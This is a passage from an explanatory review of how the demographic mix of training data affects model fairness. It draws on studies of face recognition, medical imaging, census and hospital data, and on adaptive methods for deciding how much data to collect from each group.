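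Bultygov and colleagues have a more basic doubt about the usual measure. The RFW test uses the best threshold for each group, but a real system, such as a passport gate, normally uses one threshold for everyone. If the model gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different African people than to pairs of different Caucasian people, a single threshold will produce more false matches among African people, which can go undetected in the standard test.

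They therefore set one threshold for all groups, at the point where the model wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs of different Caucasian people. The table gives the number of false matches per 1,000 pairs in the other groups.

| Training set | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUPT-Balancedface (equal shares) | 6.15 | 1.66 | 4.01 |
| Glint360K (unbalanced) | 8.82 | 7.69 | 5.96 |
| WebFace12M (unbalanced) | 6.66 | 4.77 | 5.44 |

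The balanced training set does better on this measure. The comparison with Glint360K is more informative because both models have the same architecture and training method, although the datasets still differ in size and content. Balance seems to have helped Asian people most and African people least. A false-match rate six times as high for African people is still a serious problem in, for example, a police search. The balanced model is also less accurate overall, so it probably misses more genuine matches.

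Bultygov and colleagues propose a method that narrows these gaps further without retraining the model. It estimates how crowded the model's representation is around each face and lowers the similarity score of two faces in a crowded region, where the model tends to represent different people similarly. This correction reduced the WebFace12M model's false matches from 6.66 to 1.71 per 1,000 for African people and from 4.77 to 1.19 for Asian people. The method measures crowding by comparing each face with a reference set of 54,000 people, and most of the benefit appeared only once that set had equal numbers of people from each combination of race and gender. Equal counts can therefore be valuable in a reference set even if the training set is unequal.

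### Changing the mix but not the size

The deepfake study by Wu and colleagues held the size of the training set fixed, so it separates the effect of balance from the effect of size. The results may not carry over to face verification, which is a different task from deepfake detection, but they are the clearest recent evidence in favour of balance.

With the balanced set, all four detectors had higher overall accuracy and smaller differences in false-alarm rates between groups. The benefit was largest at strict thresholds. When only 1 in 1,000 real videos was allowed to raise a false alarm, a detector called Adapter caught 97.8% of fakes after balanced training and 79.9% after skewed training. However, for two of the detectors, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy was slightly larger with balanced training (3.39 points against 3.05, and 2.47 against 2.46).

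Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos in each training set. The skewed set was 65% male, 40% White and 11% Black. This time the accuracy gap was smaller with balanced training for all four detectors. For TALL, for example, it was 1.2 points with the balanced set and 4.4 with the skewed one.

The estimates are imprecise. The test set has only 291 real videos, or about 36 for each of the eight combinations of gender and race, so a single false alarm changes a group's rate by nearly three points. For TALL, the 95% interval for the measure of unequal false alarms runs from 12 to 50 with balanced training and from 41 to 66 with skewed training. The intervals for the other three detectors also overlap. The intervals leave out the variation from retraining each detector. The result is persuasive mainly because nearly all of the eight pairs of detectors,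 at two sizes, changed in the same direction.

This result is compatible with the one from Gwilliam and colleagues. Wu and colleagues compared equal shares with a mix that favoured groups who are usually well represented, and Gwilliam and colleagues found the same pattern in that comparison. A training set with 60% Caucasian faces had a variance of 20.35, against 13.53 for equal shares. The training sets that did better than equal shares were skewed towards a group that the model served badly. Existing collections are rarely skewed in that direction. In CASIA-WebFace, a widely used training set, 63.4% of people are Caucasian and 7.4% are African, so a developer who starts from such data would probably gain from moving towards equal shares, and might gain more by giving some groups more than an equal share.

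### When people in a group count unequally

All these shares depend on giving each person one of four labels. Gwilliam and colleagues acknowledge that BUPT-Balancedface sometimes assigns these labels regardless of a person's actual or self-described ethnicity. Neto and colleagues replaced the labels with scores. They trained a classifier to estimate how strongly each photograph belongs to each of the four groups, and averaged the scores for each person.

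They then removed half of the 7,000 African people from the training set, choosing the half in different ways. Accuracy on African faces was 93.4% with the full set. It fell to 92.8% when they kept the half with the highest African scores, 91.9% when they kept a random half, and 90.0% when they kept the half with the lowest scores. So training with 3,500 African people could give quite different accuracy, depending on which people they kept. The effect was smaller for Indian faces (94.7% with the highest-scoring half and 93.8% with the lowest). For Asian and Caucasian faces, it hardly mattered which half they kept.

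If some people contribute more useful data than others, equal numbers of people do not guarantee equal amounts of useful data. Neto and colleagues therefore tried to balance the groups' average scores. Their simplest method repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring person from the group with the lowest average. A variant adds up the scores of each person's photographs, so it tends to keep people with many photographs. The table compares both methods with random removal, which keeps the number of people in each group about equal.

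| People left | How they were chosen | Mean accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | everyone | 94.79% | 1.39 |
| 24,500 | at random | 94.36% | 1.39 |
| 24,500 | by average score | 94.65% | 1.13 |
| 24,500 | by total score | 94.80% | 0.97 |
| 14,000 | at random | 91.75% | 1.62 |
| 14,000 | by average score | 91.75% | 0.55 |

Removing an eighth of the people by total score reduced the spread without lowering mean accuracy. Much of the smaller spread in the last row comes from lower accuracy for Caucasian faces, which fell by 1.8 points compared with random removal, while accuracy for African and Asian faces rose by about one point. Another of the paper's methods, which also accounts for the number of people in each group, gave about the same spread as random removal at three of the four sizes and a larger one with 21,000 people left (1.60 against 1.44).

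Neto and colleagues argue that Gwilliam and colleagues did not test truly balanced data, because equal counts had left the scores unbalanced. The dispute is partly about the word "balanced". Both studies found that equal numbers of people from each group did not give the most even results, and a dataset with balanced scores can have quite unequal numbers.

The classifier learned from the dataset's own labels, so a high score means that a face is easy to sort into one of four categories, as Neto and colleagues point out. Some low scores probably reflect wrong labels, but the main results were similar after the researchers corrected labels that disagreed with the scores. A larger worry is that the method may remove people of mixed ancestry, or anyone whose looks don't fit the categories. The RFW test uses the same four categories and comes from the same research group, so it might not reveal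 any harm to those people.

### Synthetic faces

Developers can generate as many faces as they need for an underrepresented group without photographing anyone, but image generators learn from the same unbalanced collections. In *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024) sorted the output of three generators with a classifier trained on BUPT-Balancedface. The classifier labelled 8,290 of the 10,000 people generated by DCFace, one of the three, as Caucasian and 252 as African.

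The researchers generated faces until they had 1,250 synthetic people in each group, and combined these with 5,000 real people in equal shares. In nearly all tests with the combined data, fairness stayed the same or got worse, even compared with unbalanced real data. Synthetic data did improve accuracy in some cases, especially when it came from diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing random noise.

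One possible reason is that a generator trained on few African faces can produce more of them but can't add much of the variety missing from its training data. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, ran into this problem while building a balanced synthetic dataset. Their generator takes age, race and gender as inputs, so they could request equal numbers of each. But for combinations that were rare in the real data, the invented people were unusually alike. Filtering out near-duplicates and flawed images cut the number of invented people from about 28,000 to 15,000. The finished dataset has roughly ten pictures of each person and is still far closer to equal shares than the real collections they examined, but the filtering left its age groups noticeably less even.

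## When a group's share of the data makes little difference

Equal and equitable allocation are both based on the premise that a model does better on a group when that group gets a larger share of the training data. In the face recognition experiments, this was true of African faces but not of Asian ones. A group's sensitivity to share is how much the model's accuracy on that group changes when the group's share changes and the total amount of data stays fixed. On other kinds of data, researchers have found sensitivities ranging from nothing measurable to about 13 percentage points.

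### Where a larger share helps

The chest X-ray experiments by Larrazabal and colleagues support the premise. Networks trained only on men did worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. The result held for three network designs and both the NIH and CheXpert collections.

Training on only one sex was not significantly better for that sex than training on a balanced set, although the threshold for significance was strict, so the test could have missed a small gain. No mix of the sexes removed the pneumothorax gap that Weng and colleagues found in the NIH images.

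Rolf and colleagues varied the shares of two groups from 0% to 100% in five datasets, with ten trials for each mix.

| Dataset and task | Groups | Training examples | Where average error rose sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4: does the object move by air or land? | animals, vehicles | 10,000 | below 10% or above 80% animals |
| ISIC: is the skin lesion malignant? | patients 55 and over, under 55 | 4,092 | below 20% older patients |
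| Goodreads: what rating goes with this book review? | history, fantasy | 50,000 | no sharp rise |
| Mooc: will the online student earn a certificate? | secondary education or less, more than secondary | 3,897 | no sharp rise |
| Adult: does the person earn over $50,000? | women, men | 10,771 | no sharp rise |

Even in the last three datasets, the lowest average error required some data from both groups. Diminishing returns explain much of this pattern. In an invented example, a group's error is 2% + 200%/√n, where n is the number of examples from that group. With 10,000 examples in total, raising the group's share from 1% to 10% cuts its error from 22% to 8.3%, but raising it from 40% to 50% cuts the error only from 5.2% to 4.8%.

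Rolf and colleagues also tested whether reweighting could make up for a poor mix of groups. Importance weighting weights each example by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the training data, so examples from a group with 20% of the population and 5% of the data get a weight of 4. Another method, group distributionally robust optimization, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest error.

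Importance weighting and concentrating on the worst-served group both helped most when one group was very scarce, and the benefit shrank as the shares approached their best values. On the two image datasets, concentrating on the worst-served group reduced group errors more than importance weighting did. Importance weighting had little effect on the Mooc and Adult data and increased the error on Goodreads. Even for scarce groups, reweighting gained less than a well-chosen mix would have. Developers should therefore expect some help from reweighting when they have hardly any data from a group, but not much when they already have a moderate share.

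### Eleven mixes for every attribute

Most studies of this kind split each dataset in only one or two ways, which makes it hard to tell why a group's share matters for some groups and not others. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues compared many splits of the same data. They trained a model on a random sample of a dataset, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on a second set of examples. For each attribute, such as sex, they built 11 fine-tuning sets of the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They did nine runs for each mix, using three starting models and three random selections of data.

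They then fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy as its share rose, and averaged the slopes of the two groups. The accuracy slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as a group goes from none of the data to all of it. The table gives their results, in percentage points, for models in which fine-tuning could change every parameter. (The largest slope in their published figures for this version is 0.129.)

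| Data and task | Rise in accuracy as a group's share goes from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR: fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays | frontal or side view 3.4; portable or fixed scanner 2.6; age 0.9; sex 0.4; race −0.3; random split 0.0 |
| HAM10000: malignant skin lesions | source collection 12.9; place on the body 8.2; sex 5.8; age 4.9; random split −1.0 |
| Civil Comments: toxic online comments | mentions sexual orientation 9.4; race 3.7; religion 3.1; gender 2.3; year of comment 1.3; random split 0.8 |

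The random splits provide a useful baseline, because a group chosen at random shouldn't need its own data. In HAM10000, the random split still had a slope of −1.0 points, so an effect of about that size means little there. For skin lesions, the effects of sex and age were much larger. In the X-rays, sex and race made almost no difference.

That seems to conflict with Larrazabal and colleagues, who found that the share of women mattered for chest X-rays. But "0% women" means different things in the two experiments. Larrazabal and colleagues started from a network trained on everyday photographs, so at 0% women the network had been trained on no X-rays of women at all. Alloula and colleagues started from a model already trained on 33,237 X-rays of both sexes. When they trained models from scratch instead, the effects of share on a measure of prediction error were up to about ten times as large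 as when they retrained only the final layer of an existing model. The studies also covered different diseases. Larrazabal and colleagues averaged over 14, while Alloula and colleagues looked only at fluid around the lungs.

A straight line is a crude summary. Alloula and colleagues found that the slopes were on average about twice as steep when a group's share of the data was between 0% and 10% or between 90% and 100%. This agrees with the sharp rises at extreme shares in some of Rolf and colleagues' datasets. Averaging two groups' slopes can also hide a case where one group needs its own data and the other doesn't.

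They used a line because the learning-curve formula from Rolf and colleagues gave unstable results. For one sex in the X-ray data, the estimate of τ, which governs the benefit of data from all groups, was 3,137 with an uncertainty of 13,746. If a group's error barely responds to its share, nobody can estimate from the data how quickly it responds. A developer in this position can't use the formula to calculate the best allocation for that attribute, but probably doesn't need one.

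### Which groups respond to their share

Developers often assume that extra data will help a group most when the group starts with little data, when the model initially performs poorly on it, or when the outcome is rare in it. Alloula and colleagues tested whether each of these factors predicted how much a group's prediction error changed with its share of the data.

| Correlation with the effect of share | X-rays | Skin lesions | Comments |
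|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share of the original data | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Starting model's accuracy on the group | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Class imbalance in the group | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.95 |

None of these explanations worked in all three datasets, and none worked for skin lesions. Patients with support devices, such as tubes, made up 23% of the X-ray data, yet the model's accuracy on them did not improve with a larger share when only the final layer was retrained. But the paper's conclusion that existing explanations fail is a little too strong. In the comments data, starting accuracy and class imbalance were almost perfectly correlated with the effect of share, and starting accuracy was also significant for the X-rays. A developer could still learn something from these explanations, but not enough to rely on them in a new dataset.

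Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents the groups differently. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the final layer uses that list to make a decision. If X-rays of sick men and sick women produce similar lists, and so do those of healthy men and healthy women, a final layer that has learned to separate sick from healthy men will also work for women. Front and side views of the chest look very different, so the final layer may need examples of both.

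Total variation distance measures how different two groups' representations are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to any one set of outcomes:

TV(P, Q) = the maximum over all sets S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

The distance between two groups is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For example, if a feature is present in 50% of one group and 80% of the other, the distance for that feature is 0.3.

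Now take two models with the same representation, whose final layers learned from different mixes of the groups. If the distance between the groups is at most ε among positive examples, and also at most ε among negative ones, then for either group

|change in the group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples. A model's accuracy on a group's positive examples is the probability that their representations fall in the region that the final layer labels positive. Because the groups' representations are similar, this probability is within ε of the probability for all positive examples. The same holds for negative examples and for the other model. A group's accuracy can therefore change by at most the change in overall accuracy plus ε for each model. With ε = 0.03 and an overall change of 0.2 points, changing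 the mix could not move either group's accuracy by more than 6.2 points.

The bound guarantees that a group's share has little effect when the distance between groups is small, but the effect can also be small when the distance is large. The distance is also hard to measure. Alloula and colleagues compared the groups on one number of the representation at a time and averaged the distances. Two groups can match on every number and still differ in how the numbers vary together, so this average can be smaller than the distance in the theorem. The average can help predict which attributes matter, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it. Small test sets can make the measured distance too large. In HAM10000, with only 1,000 test images, even random groups appeared to be more than 0.25 apart, which would allow accuracy to change by over 50 points.

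### Testing the explanation

The clearest illustration is an experiment in which a model had to say whether handwritten digits were even or odd. The researchers coloured half the digits red and half green, and divided them into low and high, split at five. Colour is irrelevant to the task, but a model that has seen only low digits has had no examples from which to learn that 8 is even. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green ones.

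Changing the share of red digits barely affected accuracy on either colour, but accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply as their share fell. The colour groups and the digit groups were the same size, had the same proportion of even numbers and started with the same accuracy, so none of the usual explanations could explain the difference.

In the X-rays, skin lesions and comments, groups with more distinct representations were also more sensitive to their share of the training data. When the researchers retrained whole models or trained them from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. The lowest is weak, and each dataset had only four to ten real attributes. Distinctness was the only proposed explanation that correlated with sensitivity in the expected direction in every dataset, though starting accuracy did about as well for the comments.

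To test whether separation between groups' representations makes a model sensitive to their shares of the data, Alloula and colleagues added a penalty during the initial training on X-rays that pushed the representations together. The distance between them fell by 13%, and the effect of share on accuracy fell from 1.0 point to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The penalty could have removed the effect by making the model worse at using what it learned from either group, so this is only weak evidence that separation causes the sensitivity. The penalty is not a remedy, because it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points to remove a one-point effect.

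The most practical test used CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two large radiology models each trained on over a million images. In both, representations differed more between imaging conditions, such as front and side views, than by age, ethnicity or sex. Alloula and colleagues correctly predicted that balancing the views or the scanning procedures would matter most. Doing so raised the average accuracy of the groups by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. However, the comparison seems to be with training sets that left a group out entirely, so a developer who already has some images of each view would probably gain less.

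Balancing the types of image in a dataset may help demographic groups indirectly. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) report in *FairLLaVA* that several models that write radiology reports do worse for White patients in MIMIC-CXR, even though these are the largest group. They suggest that possible causes include differences between groups in scanners and X-ray views. If so, adding more White patients would do little, but adding the kinds of X-ray that each group lacks might help.

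The explanation has important limits. All the tasks had yes-or-no answers, and every attribute had only two groups. Alloula and colleagues point out that a model may be insensitive to the split between White and non-White patients but still need data from particular non-White ethnic groups. They do not offer a way to calculate the best share, and they warn that people could misuse their findings to avoid paying for data from marginalized groups.

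### A gap that no mix closed

A larger share can improve a group's accuracy without removing its disadvantage. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, tested this with images from the ISIC archive. They used linear programming to choose training sets with exact proportions of each sex and age group, and equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. They trained models on seven mixes of men and women, from all men to all women, and tested each model on a balanced set. Each mix had five results, one per random selection.

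The performance gap between men and women broadly followed their shares of the training images, but not symmetrically. An ordinary network did better on men when men supplied at least 75% of the images. It did about equally well on both sexes when the numbers were equal and when women supplied 95%, and it did better on women only when there were no images of men. About 176 images of men, out of 3,528, were apparently enough to prevent a gap. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that the network picks up male-specific visual clues too readily, but they did not test this.

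For age, they compared three training mixes:

| Training mix | 50 or under | 51–60 | 61–70 | 71–80 | Over 80 | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly younger | 35% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 4,740 |
| Balanced | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4,120 |
| Mostly older | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 35% | 2,348 |

The networks did best on the youngest patients with every training mix, even the mostly older one, in which this group supplied only about 117 images and people over 80 supplied about 822. The mix did have some effect, as networks did better on patients aged 71 to 80 after balanced training than after mostly younger training. But no mix came close to reversing the order of the age groups.

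Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions harder to recognize on older skin. The youngest group may also be easier to classify because its malignant lesions came mostly from people close to 50, while its benign ones came from people of all ages up to 50. A network could therefore use signs of youth as a clue that a lesion is benign, and more images of older patients wouldn't remove that advantage.

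One reason for caution about these results is that the mostly older set was only half the size of the mostly younger one, so the experiment changed the total amount of data as well as each group's share. The researchers also did no significance tests, because they had so few runs. When they tried the networks on smartphone photographs from Brazil, the networks still performed best on the youngest patients, but the link between the sex mix of the training data and the performance gap between the sexes was weaker.

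### When the model is the obstacle

Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, combined a theoretical case for unequal shares with experiments in which changing the shares often failed. Their theory covers a simple case in which a person's label depends on whether a single score, plus random noise, exceeds a threshold. If σ is the size of the noise in a group and n is its number of examples, the expected gap in error between groups 0 and 1 is

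√(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁)

The gap disappears when n₀/n₁ = σ₀²/σ₁². A group with three times as much noise needs nine times as many examples, or 1,800 out of 2,000. If the noise differs enough, no division of a limited number of examples will close the gap.

The formula overestimates how much additional data can reduce error. It predicts that both groups' errors will become equal with unlimited data, but with labels this noisy, the group with noisier labels would normally still have a higher error.

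Borza and colleagues then trained models to predict income from US census data, using 21 mixes for each of race, age and gender. Changing a group's share had little effect on the results for that group unless the share was close to 0% or 100%. The models combined many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. Making the models more complex, by allowing more trees and more questions per tree, narrowed the gaps between groups whatever the mix. It usually improved overall accuracy too, although the most complex models lost some accuracy.

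This fits with Chen and colleagues' result on census data, where more data for everyone narrowed the gap between women and men. A developer whose model misses high earners more often among women than among men might therefore be disappointed by collecting more records from women alone. The developer could first try a more flexible model, which would cost almost nothing.

### When a larger share brings in different data

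In most experiments, researchers raise a group's share by drawing more people from the same source. Hospitals and companies often have to use another source. Borza and colleagues compared the two situations by predicting whether intensive-care patients would recover. When they drew patients from all the available records, a group's results improved or stayed the same as its share rose. Age was the only attribute for which some mix gave both groups equal results. For ethnicity and for gender, one group did better whatever the mix.

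When researchers had to choose whole hospitals to sample from, raising the share of one ethnic group or gender too far made results worse for everyone, including that group. This is probably because only a few hospitals have a very high proportion of any one group, so the training set comes to reflect those hospitals' patients and practices.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, found the same problem in records from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added up to 1,000 from another, and tested it on 400 patients from the first. Increases in an ethnic group's share of the data were not significantly related to changes in the model's accuracy for that group. Adding only patients from that group didn't reliably help either, and adding more patients did not lead to larger gains. At one hospital, adding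 data from any other hospital improved accuracy for White and Black patients but reduced it for those labelled "Other".

Some of this unpredictability is probably chance, because a group that makes up a tenth of 400 test patients has only 40 people. But Tan and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower when the model predicted the outcome for a much larger or smaller share of a group than actually had it. Part of this is arithmetic, since a model that predicts the outcome for 30% of a group when only 10% have it must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. Adding data from a hospital where the outcome is much more common can make the model predict it too often, even if many of the added patients belong to the right group. Adjusting the model's predicted probabilities after training helped, and combining this with added data worked best.

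Balancing can also create new patterns in the data. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* using causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to their effects. Selecting equal numbers of sick and healthy people from each sex doesn't generally produce the data that would exist if there were no arrow from sex to disease.

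Suppose, for example, that half of men and half of women smoke. Among men, 80% of smokers and 40% of non-smokers get a disease. Among women, 35% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers do. The developer selects 200 sick and 200 healthy people of each sex, so that sex no longer predicts disease in the dataset. Sick women make up half of the women selected but only 20% of women in the population, and seven in eight sick women smoke. As a result, 64% of the women in the balanced dataset smoke, compared with 46% of the men, although the two sexes smoke equally often in the population.

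The selection has removed one association and created another. A further fairness method that assumes smoking is unrelated to sex would then be wrong about the data. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that balancing should not be a default, and that developers should choose a method based on the causal structure of their problem. But developers often don't know that structure, especially for images.

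### Choosing what to balance

Someone who favours equal shares has to say why these groups are the ones to balance. For the X-ray model in the table above, going from no women to all women in the training data changed accuracy by 0.4 points on average across the sexes, so paying for equal numbers of men and women would be a poor use of money if accuracy were the only aim. Front and side views matter more, and a dataset with equal numbers of each sex could still have almost no side views.

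The same evidence weakens the case for giving more data to the worst-served group, because poor results alone don't show that a group needs a larger share. Results for older patients with skin lesions were worse with every mix of training data, and high-earning women might gain more from a better model than from more records. If the total amount of data is fixed, giving such a group more also takes data from other groups, whose results may be more sensitive to the loss.

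These findings are not a reason to leave a group out of the training data. The effects of share tend to be largest near 0%, and a finding for one task may not hold for another. For example, sex hardly mattered for fluid around the lungs but changed accuracy on skin lesions by nearly six points. A developer also needs enough test data from a group to find out whether its share matters.

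## Collecting data when the learning curves are unknown

To calculate a group's best share, a developer needs the group's learning curve, but measuring the curve takes data that the developer may not have yet. Developers usually collect data in stages and use the early data to plan the rest. They can extrapolate each group's curve from a small pilot sample, keep sampling whichever group has the highest error, or spend each new part of the budget where it seems likely to help most. These procedures can produce very different datasets, and they place different demands on the people who supply the data.

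### Extending the curves from a pilot sample

Rolf and colleagues tried the pilot approach on their Goodreads data, where a model predicts ratings from reviews of history and fantasy books. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each group.
2. Train models on subsets of the pilot and fit a learning curve to each group's errors.
3. Use the curves to forecast both groups' errors for every possible split of a new training set, and pick the split that makes the higher of the two errors as low as possible.
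4. Collect the new training set with that split.

The researchers simulated the last step by drawing fresh reviews from the full dataset. They built training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews and repeated the procedure ten times, with a new pilot each time. Averaged over the ten trials, the recommended split had a lower worst-group error at every size than equal allocation or proportional allocation (38% history reviews). It did not raise the average error over all reviews.

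But the ten pilots gave different recommended splits, and the differences grew with the size of the new training set. The table shows the range of recommended shares, apparently for history reviews.

| Size of the new training set | Lowest recommended share | Highest recommended share |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 14% |
| 40,000 | 0.002% | 82% |

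For the largest set, the allocation based on one pilot included about one history review, and the allocation based on another included nearly 33,000. Shares close to zero are not very surprising, because in the curves that Rolf and colleagues fitted to the full dataset, the error on history reviews depended much more on the total number of reviews than on the number of history reviews. Fantasy reviews could therefore mostly replace history reviews. The 82% share is harder to explain, and probably comes from a badly estimated curve.

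Learning curves that agree on small samples can diverge on larger ones. Suppose a pilot finds that a group's error is 22% with 100 examples and 12% with 400. The curve 2% + 200%/√n passes through both points, and so does 165%/n^0.437, which has no error floor. The two curves still nearly agree at 1,600 examples, where they give 7% and 6.5%. But reaching 3% error takes 40,000 examples on the first curve and about 9,500 on the second. Rolf and colleagues recommend treating a pilot's results as one signal among many, especially when the new dataset will be much larger than the pilot.

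### Refitting the curves along the way

A developer can limit this risk by buying data in batches and fitting the curves again after each one. Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, built a system that works this way:

1. Fit a curve of the form b/n^a to each group's loss on random subsets of the data, with more weight on the larger subsets, which are less noisy. (Loss is a measure of error that also penalizes confident wrong answers more than hesitant ones.)
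2. Calculate the purchases that minimize the groups' total loss plus a penalty for each group whose loss is above average. The developer chooses how strong the penalty is.
3. Buy only part of this amount, stopping when the ratio between the largest and smallest groups has changed by a set limit. Then go back to the first step, until the money runs out.

The limit exists because one group's data can change another group's learning curve. When Tae and Whang added only photographs of White men to a face dataset, the loss fell for White women and rose for most other groups.

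In a test with pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, collecting all the data at once increased the largest gap between any group's loss and the overall loss from 0.69 to 1.17. Collecting it in batches instead reduced the gap to between 0.40 and 0.49.

The table compares batch buying with buying equal amounts for every group. Each group started with the same amount of data, and the figures are the average gap between a group's loss and the overall loss.

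| Dataset | Groups | Before buying | Equal amounts | Slice Tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 kinds of clothing | 0.283 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| UTKFace | 8 combinations of race and sex | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| AdultCensus | 4 combinations of race and sex | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

The advantage was much larger for clothes than for people. For faces, it was about as large as the uncertainty in the results. The improvement on census data was more certain but small, and in a similar test, achieving an improvement required very uneven purchases. Starting from 150 records per group, the system spent a budget of 500 on 333 records from one group, 164 from another, three from a third and none from the fourth.

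Even inaccurate learning curves can be useful. With only 30 pictures of each kind of clothing to start from, the fitted curves were very noisy, yet Slice Tuner still reduced the average gap from 0.317 to 0.259, compared with 0.302 when buying equal amounts of data for each kind. According to Tae and Whang, the system mainly has to identify which groups have higher or steeper curves than others, and rough curves can be enough for that.

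### Always sampling the worst-served group

A simpler rule does without curves altogether. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, propose repeating the following steps:

1. Measure the current model's loss on each group, using a fixed validation set.
2. Draw one new labelled example from the group with the highest loss.
3. Adjust the model slightly to do better on that example.

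The final model is the average of all the models along the way. The aim is maximin, applied to the groups' losses.

Abernethy and colleagues prove that the rule achieves this aim when the loss is convex, as in logistic regression, so that any minimum training finds is the lowest one. After T steps, the expected loss of the worst-served group exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most a constant divided by √T, plus an allowance for errors in measuring the groups' losses. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the first term. The second term depends on the group with the fewest validation examples, so even this rule requires a reasonable amount of data from every group.

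In a test on 101,766 hospital records, the rule improved predictions of readmission for the two oldest age groups compared with ordinary training. In two smaller tests, the highest group loss fell while the other groups' losses mostly rose. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because they are not convex, but the rule also helped the worst-served group in a test with a small network.

Measurement mistakes matter more when the developer starts with little data. If a few lucky results make a group look well served, the rule stops sampling it and may never collect the examples that would correct the mistake. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) found that purely greedy rules can settle on a poor mix because they always sample the group that currently looks worst instead of occasionally exploring others.

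A more basic problem is that the rule depends on how high a group's error is, but not on how fast it falls as data is added. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that if one group's error stays the highest however the model changes, training will concentrate on that group alone. Their remedy is to draw each example from the whole population with probability p, and otherwise from the worst-served group.

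In the earlier example, group A is 20% of the population and has an error floor of 0.12. With 1,000 examples, worst-group sampling would collect about 953 from A and 47 from B. With a fair coin, about 500 examples would come from A as the worst-served group and 500 from the population, including 100 from A. The total would be about 600 from A and 400 from B, which happens to be the split with the lowest average error. A coin with different odds would have given a higher average error, and the developer can't know the best odds in advance.

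### Spending where the next batch helps most

The adaptive algorithm from Cai and colleagues accounts for the speed of learning. Before each purchase, the developer estimates how much spending the next sum of money on each group would improve the results, and spends it where the improvement is largest. Improvement is measured by the developer's stated aim, such as a weighted sum of the groups' performances. The developer needs to know only the slope of each learning curve at the current amount of data, not the whole curve.

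The table shows the algorithm's steps when the errors for groups A and B are 90/n_A and 10/n_B, with no floor. The aim is to minimize average error in a population that is 20% A and 80% B. The developer starts with 100 examples from each group and buys 100 more at a time.

| Examples from A, B | Fall in average error from 100 more A | From 100 more B | Next purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 9.0 points | 4.0 points | A |
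| 200, 100 | 3.0 | 4.0 | B |
| 200, 200 | 3.0 | 1.3 | A |
| 300, 200 | 1.5 | 1.3 | A |
| 400, 200 | 0.9 | 1.3 | B |
| 400, 300 | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |
| 500, 300 | 0.6 | 0.7 | B |
| 500, 400 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |

The developer finishes with 600 examples from A and 400 from B, the population-optimal allocation, without using the formula for it. With worst-group sampling from the same start, the developer would buy only examples from A and finish with 900 from A and 100 from B.

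Cai and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the best affordable allocation if returns diminish steadily, the aim is a weighted sum, and one group's data don't change the value of another's. This works because each batch from a group is worth less than the one before, so taking the best available batch each time picks the most valuable batches overall. The last condition fails when transfer is strong, but the algorithm still found the best allocation in the four-country example. It also came close in random tests with two to ten groups, and closer as the purchases got smaller.

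Those tests all used smooth curves with diminishing returns. A group whose error stays flat at first and then drops would seem to benefit little from more data, and the algorithm could stop collecting data from it too early. Estimating the slopes also requires repeated training, which can take a lot of computation.

### A simulation of genetic risk scores

Cai and colleagues tested the algorithm on polygenic risk scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease. Real scores tend to be less accurate for people of African descent. The main reason seems to be that 78% of the people in the underlying genetic studies are of European ancestry and 2% are of African ancestry.

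The researchers simulated one chromosome for 200,000 people of European descent and 200,000 of African descent, and gave 5% of each group an invented disease. They trained a separate model for each group on pairs of one person with the disease and one without. The developer starts with 500 pairs from each group and buys 100 at a time, up to a total of 5,000. Pairs cost the same in both groups.

Performance is measured by the gain per person from a hypothetical treatment that costs 5 units and is worth 100 to someone who would otherwise get the disease. Treating everyone gains nothing on average, because the benefit to the 5% who would get the disease exactly covers the cost of treating everyone. A perfect model would gain 4.75 units per person, because only those who need the treatment would get it. The table gives the average gain over 50 simulations.

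| Training pairs from the group | African descent | European descent |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.69 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 2.31 | 0.45 |
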